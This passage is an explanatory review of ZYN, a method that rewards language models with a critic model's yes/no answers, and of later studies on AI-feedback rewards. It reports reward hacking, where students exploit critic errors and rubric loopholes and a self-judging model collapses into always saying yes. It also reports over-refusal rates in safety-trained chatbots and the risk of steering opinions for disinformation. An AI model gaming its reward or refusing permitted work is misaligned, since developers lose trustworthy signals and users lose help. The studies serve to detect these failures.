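Gallego warns that the ability to steer a model towards any opinion could be used to spread disinformation, influence public opinion and interfere with democratic processes. He calls for guidelines on responsible use. His experiment illustrates the concern, since he could steer the model towards the opposite opinion by negating the reward, without new data or a new question.

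### Prompts for image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion often need elaborate prompts, and some small language models specialise in writing them. Gallego started with one of these, a distil-GPT-2 model with 82 million parameters, and trained it separately for each of six styles. Flan-T5-large supplied the reward by answering questions such as "Is this text describing a futuristic scene?"

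The average over the six styles rose from 0.51 to 0.71, but the gains were uneven. Futuristic scenes rose from 0.74 to 0.99, fantasy scenes from 0.79 to 0.98, and award-winning photographs from 0.65 to 0.97. Studio portraits rose from 0.12 to 0.35, gothic landscapes at night from 0.57 to 0.68, and colourful floral scenes from 0.15 to 0.27.

Gallego calls the difference significant for every style. He scored 20 prompts per style, and the scores varied widely. The floral prompts, for example, scored 0.27 ± 0.30 after training. If the figures after the ± are standard deviations and the samples are independent, the gains for floral scenes and gothic landscapes are only about one and a half times their standard errors, so either could be due to chance. The gains for the other four styles are much larger than their standard errors.

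These averages also describe selected prompts. For both the original and the trained model, Gallego generated five candidates and kept the best (best-of-5 sampling), presumably by the critic's score. The comparison is therefore fair, but a user who generates a single prompt should expect worse results. For example, a model that writes a suitable prompt one time in three has an 87% chance of producing at least one suitable prompt in five attempts.

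Gallego also writes that the trained models avoid repetition and do not overfit to the words of the question. His samples only partly support this. A prompt for a gothic landscape describes the "valley of the dead at night" and scores 0.95 without the word "gothic". But the futuristic sample opens with "a futuristic cyberpunk future space village village", and the sample for award-winning photographs includes the words "award winning photograph". That phrase may well help an image generator, but it is also the easiest way to get a "Yes" from the critic. The critic scored only the prompts. Gallego shows images made from some of them but reports no ratings of the images.

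### Sorting reviews by quality and variety

The sixth experiment applies ZYN to quality-diversity search, which looks for a varied collection of good results instead of a single best one. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes a common version, MAP-Elites. The algorithm divides the possible results into a grid of cells, for instance by a story's genre and how happily it ends. It picks a story from the grid, produces a variation on it, and finds the cell where the new story belongs. It keeps the new story if that cell is empty or the new story is better than the one already there. The usual measure of success, the QD score, adds up the quality of the best result in every cell.

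Gallego simplified this to sorting a single batch. XGen-7B, an instruction-tuned model from Salesforce, wrote 500 film reviews, each with an assigned sentiment and focus, such as the plot or the soundtrack. The same model was also the critic. Five questions measured quality, such as whether the review mentioned specific scenes or ended with a recommendation, and another five identified the review's focus.

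The ZYN paper tested two ways of measuring sentiment. One used only the "Yes" score for a single question, "Is the previous review positive?" The other combined eight questions, on topics such as pacing and acting, and compared the "Yes" and "No" scores for each.

The single question filled 73 cells with a QD score of 640, and the eight questions filled 76 cells with a score of 770. Most of the 130-point gain came from better reviews. The average quality per cell rose from 8.77 to 10.13, which accounts for about 100 points over 73 cells. The rest came from the three extra cells.

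The samples suggest why. With the single question, the best text in some of the most negative cells was not a review. In one cell, XGen-7B declined to write anything negative, and in another it asked which film to review. Neither text is positive, so each presumably got a low "Yes" score and was placed among the harshest reviews. With the eight questions, the same cells held reviews that attacked the films.

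Gallego concludes that the combined version is more robust to reward hacking. The result is useful, but the experiment did not test reward hacking, because XGen-7B never received the scores and could not adapt to them. The comparison also changes both the number of questions and the use of "No", so either could explain the improvement. A third version with one question and both answers would have separated their effects.

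*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* tests the general idea more rigorously, with a real search of 2,000 rounds, five repetitions, and a study with human readers. People agreed with the AI's categories for the resulting texts 83% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (80%). Agreement on quality weakened for scores between 0.995 and 1, possibly because the search had found phrasings that the AI overrated. Averages like the 0.99 for futuristic prompts are close to that range.

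### Comparisons that Gallego did not make

Gallego did not train any student with pairwise comparisons and a preference model, so his experiments cannot show what ZYN loses by leaving them out. A direct test would train two copies of the same student, using the same prompts and judging model. For one copy, PPO would use the judge's yes/no answers directly. For the other, the judge would label pairs of texts to train a preference model, as in Constitutional AI. Readers could then compare the two students' texts without knowing which student wrote which.

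The effect of a stronger critic is also unknown. Gallego expects ZYN to improve as better instruction-tuned models appear, which is plausible given how much weak judges hurt results in Yang and colleagues' experiments. But he used Flan-T5-large for image prompts and Flan-T5-XL for gun opinions, and these tasks are too different for a comparison to show whether a larger critic helps.

Gallego acknowledges that automatic measures are an imperfect substitute for human judgment, and advises anyone applying ZYN to a new task to have people carefully check both the critic and the student's texts. He says he ran a human evaluation on a subset of samples from each experiment, but gives no ratings, sample sizes or agreement rates.

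## What later tests show about rewards taken directly from a language model

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) later ran a comparison close to the one missing from Gallego's experiments. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, they trained one student directly on a language model's scores and another on a reward model that had learned from the same language model's preferences. They called the first method direct-RLAIF. They credit Kwon and colleagues' prompted rewards as an inspiration and do not cite ZYN. Most of the studies below do not cite ZYN either, but they test choices that Gallego also had to make.

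### Direct rewards and trained reward models

In direct-RLAIF, the critic rates a response from 1 to 10, and the reward is the expected rating, rescaled to a range of −1 to 1. This is the same calculation as Zhuang and colleagues' graded relevance score, with ten possible answers instead of ZYN's two.

Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid a problem they call staleness. A reward model usually learns from texts that the student wrote before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the student, its texts look less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Developers can collect labels on newer texts and retrain the reward model, but this takes time and the new model will go stale too. A general-purpose critic never learned from the student's early texts, so it cannot go stale in this sense, though it may still misjudge an unusual text.

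The main test was summarising Reddit posts, with the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 as both student and critic. Human raters preferred the direct-RLAIF student's summaries to those of the supervised starting model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the student that used a trained reward model. When raters saw the two students' summaries side by side, they chose the direct-RLAIF summary 60% of the time. Direct-RLAIF also worked for helpful dialogue, where raters preferred the trained student to its starting model 66% of the time, even though the starting model was also the critic.

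These results support ZYN's choice to skip the preference model, but they do not isolate the effect of that choice, because the direct critic rated one summary at a time while the labelling model chose between two. Small models often favour an option because of its position, and Lee and colleagues showed the labelling model each pair in both orders to reduce this bias. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people's choices between summaries only 62.7% of the time, against 78.0% for the largest. Part of the 60% may still come from small models being better at rating than at comparing.

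Trained reward models still have the practical advantage that developers can use a large labelling model, because it judges each pair only once, before reinforcement learning starts. A direct critic has to score every text the student produces. But in this experiment, when the largest PaLM 2 labelled the pairs for a reward model, raters preferred the resulting student to the starting model 71% of the time, about the same as for direct-RLAIF with its small critic.

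### One question or many

Gallego recommended averaging several questions. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used a larger set to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse requests. They broke a safety policy into simple propositions, for example that a response contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. As in ZYN, the probabilities of a language model's "yes" and "no" gave each proposition a probability of being true. The total reward was

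R = R_rm + w_1 φ_1 + … + w_N φ_N

where R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness, each φ is a proposition's probability or a combination of several, and each w is a weight.

ZYN users choose the weights by hand, whereas Mu and colleagues fitted theirs to synthetic examples, with four responses to each prompt ranked from ideal to unacceptable. For any two of these responses, the loss is zero only if the better one's total reward is at least 1 higher. If the better response gets 2.0 and the worse one 1.6, the loss is 0.6, and fitting adjusts the weights to widen the gap. With so few weights, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Fitting also gives the rules enough weight to keep an unsafe answer's total reward below a safe one's, even when the helpfulness model scores the unsafe answer higher.

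In a human evaluation, the resulting rule-based chatbot had an F1 score of 97.1, against 91.7 for one trained with human safety data. This score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of responses that were not unsafe and the percentage of acceptable requests that the chatbot did not refuse. The chatbot trained on human data gave no unsafe responses but refused about 15% of acceptable requests, while the rule-based one gave unsafe responses 2.7% of the time and refused 3% of acceptable requests. A chatbot trained only to be helpful scored 95.8. The standard errors on these scores were 0.7 to 0.8, so the gap between it and the rule-based chatbot could be due to chance.

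The method depended heavily on the size of the critic. Mu and colleagues checked four models' answers against their own labels:

| Critic | Accuracy on propositions |
|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% |
| Small | 68.1% |
| Medium | 74.8% |
| Large (about the size of GPT-4) | 93.6% |

The smallest critic did worse than a coin toss. In training runs with a medium-sized student, larger critics led to fewer unnecessary refusals, while safety stayed about the same. A weak critic can therefore look adequate when only safety is measured, even if it makes the student refuse more often than it should.

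The method also needed more preparation than ZYN. Its prompts included worked examples, and the researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the wording. That is very little human data for training a chatbot, but it means the critic was not zero-shot. The 93.6% accuracy was measured on the same 518 responses, so it may somewhat overstate how well the prompts work.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, used different questions for every prompt. In their method, Soft-RLVR, a language model first turns each prompt into a checklist of yes/no questions. A request for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel" becomes three questions. The critic answers them separately, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers, so a response that meets two of the three requirements gets 0.67.

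Averaging can make such a reward less noisy, but only if the critic's errors are not strongly correlated. Suppose the error in each answer has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average over K questions is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) / K]

Averaging eight questions with independent errors reduces the variance to one eighth of that for a single question. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 56% of that for a single question, and adding more questions cannot bring it below half. Errors in ZYN could plausibly be correlated, because one critic answers every question about the same text. If it misses the irony in a film review, it may give wrong answers about the acting, the plot and the overall verdict. Averaging also cannot remove a consistent bias towards "yes".

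Dash and colleagues tested Soft-RLVR on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check. Their 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 73.9% to 85.0% after 500 steps with GPT-OSS-120B as the critic. They also ran 200-step tests in which they kept the checklists the same and changed only the critic. The student reached 84.0% with GPT-OSS-120B and 82.4% with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. With a copy of the untrained student as the critic, it scored 73.8%, no better than before training.

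This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' dialogue result, where a copy of the student was a good enough critic, but the tasks differ. Most people can tell which of two replies is more helpful even if neither is excellent, and a small model may be able to do the same. Checking whether a response has exactly 300 words is harder, and a model that often breaks such rules is probably also bad at detecting when they are broken. Whether a critic will work therefore depends on how accurately it answers the specific question, and its size alone is a poor guide to that.

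Splitting the task into questions helped the weaker critic more. With GPT-OSS-20B as the critic, checklists led to 84.2% on IFEval, compared with 80.8% for a single question about the whole response. With GPT-OSS-120B, the single question did slightly better, at 85.6% compared with 85.0%. The choice of questions also mattered. With GPT-OSS-20B, the result fell from 82.4% to 75.1% when the untrained student, rather than the stronger DeepSeek-R1, wrote the checklists. ZYN users who rely on a small critic therefore have good reason to ask several narrow, carefully written questions.

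### Probabilities and hard verdicts

Dash and colleagues counted each answer as either "yes" or "no", whereas ZYN uses the critic's probability. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward directly. The student model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered exam questions, and a critic judged whether each answer matched an expert's reference answer. The binary reward was 1 or 0, while the soft reward was based on the probability of the critic's verdict. Both were tested with three reinforcement learning algorithms and two critics, a 72-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger one's verdicts.

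The table gives the student's accuracy on 6,000 college-level questions from many subjects.

| Algorithm | Critic | Binary reward | Soft reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 72B | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| REINFORCE | 7B | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| RLOO | 72B | 28.4% | 30.6% |
| RLOO | 7B | 28.1% | 30.0% |

Soft rewards helped with two of the algorithms but not with REINFORCE++, where the larger critic's soft reward did 1.5 points worse than its hard reward. On school mathematics, soft and hard rewards were within a point of each other in all six comparisons. Su and colleagues suggest that the critic gave most mathematical answers a probability close to 0 or 1, which would make its soft rewards almost the same as hard ones. Soft rewards probably help most when answers are hard to judge and the critic's probabilities reflect that.

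This is only indirect evidence for ZYN, because Su and colleagues' critic had a reference answer to compare with. ZYN's critic has only the text and the question, so it has to judge quality. That is harder than checking whether two answers match, so its probabilities may be less informative.

Turning a critic's probability into a hard verdict can discard information, as Yue and Vance (2026) show in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained students to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". A critic without reference answers gave each answer a probability of being correct, using the same formula as ZYN, and a cut-off turned that probability into a verdict. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

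At a cut-off of 0.5, the critic accepted 70–80% of the untrained students' answers, many of them wrong, and the students learned to answer every question. So Yue and Vance raised the cut-off. At the strictest setting, an answer needed a score above 0.98, so the critic rejected "Rome", which scored 0.96, as the capital of the Roman Republic. During training, it rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that one student, Llama-3.1-8B, gave about capitals of former states. On questions not used in training, that student then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten them.

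With ZYN's probability as the reward, "Rome" would have received 0.96, far more than "I don't know". But many wrong answers would also have received more than 0.5, so the student might again have learned to answer everything. A soft reward also doesn't help if the critic scores a whole category too low.

Yue and Vance found that when a critic wrongly accepted one answer, the student mostly memorised it for that question alone, but when the critic rejected correct answers of a particular kind, the student learned to avoid the whole kind. A majority vote of five different critic models did not help, because the models made correlated errors, tending to reject the same answers. For ZYN, the corresponding risk is a critic that marks down every review of a certain genre.

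### When the student exploits the critic

Dash and colleagues also tried training without a separate critic. In Soft-SVeRL, one model writes the responses and judges them, and training updates it in both roles. In a first version without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while its measured reward rose, which they call "always-yes collapse". The model can earn more reward by writing better responses or by judging more leniently, and ordinary training does not favor the first.

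ZYN's critic is a separate model whose parameters never change, so the student cannot raise its reward by making the critic more lenient. Dash and colleagues had to add safeguards to get a similar effect, including labelled examples for the judging role and a penalty for answering "yes" on failed responses. With these, the model reached 77.0% after 100 steps.

A fixed critic still makes errors, and the student can learn to write texts that trigger them. Gallego saw a version of this problem when he used the "Yes" logit alone as the reward. Several studies in 2026 measured how this exploitation develops when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a critic checks one by one.

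Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained student models on medical and science questions with either a weak critic (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), then checked the results with a panel of three leading models. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the critic had just begun to count as met and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With the weak critic, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong critic, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The weak critic's reward kept climbing after the panel's scores had levelled off, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the plateau.

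Problems remained even with better critics, because the rubrics were incomplete. In the medical run with the strong critic, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained student's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The trained student's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a good answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or content it should avoid. Gallego's question about repetition covers something to avoid, and these results are a reason to include more questions like it, with enough weight to matter. However, the panel also consists of language models, so it may share some of the critics' faults.

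How soon a student exploits a flaw in its reward depends partly on whether the flaw favors good responses. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a critic a known bias by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature. The student exploited the bias in six of eight settings, and the total reward kept rising while the reward without the bonus stalled or fell. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It began earlier when successful responses at the start of training were about as likely as unsuccessful ones to have the feature, and later when they were less likely to have it. Six cases are few, but a plausible explanation is that when good responses often have the feature, training for quality makes it more common before the student begins to exploit the bias.

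*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) showed that one can predict which flaw a student will exploit first. Its measure, exposure, multiplies how often the untrained student produces a given kind of bad response by how often the critic accepts it. Suppose the student writes 256 responses per training step. A flaw that appears in 2% of them and that the critic accepts half the time earns about 2.6 undeserved rewards per step. A flaw that the critic accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.1% of responses earns about 0.2. The first flaw is the greater danger, although someone who audited only the critic would rank the second higher.

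Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The critic's error rate alone identified that flaw in only six. All 12 runs involved hard prompts. The training algorithm rewarded each response relative to others for the same prompt, so an undeserved reward counted for more when few other responses received a reward.

Lyu and colleagues tested only one 1.5-billion-parameter student, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and 14 known kinds of bad response. The student naturally produced these responses so rarely (19 in about 175,000) that the researchers had to train it to produce them more often. Exposure predicted only which flaw the student exploited first, and in some runs a different one later became dominant.

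A ZYN user could apply the same idea before training by generating a large batch of texts from the untrained student, scoring them with the critic, and reading the highest-scoring ones. If any of those are bad, the student already writes such texts and the critic already rewards them. This check would miss very rare flaws, so it would be worth repeating during training as the student's writing changes.
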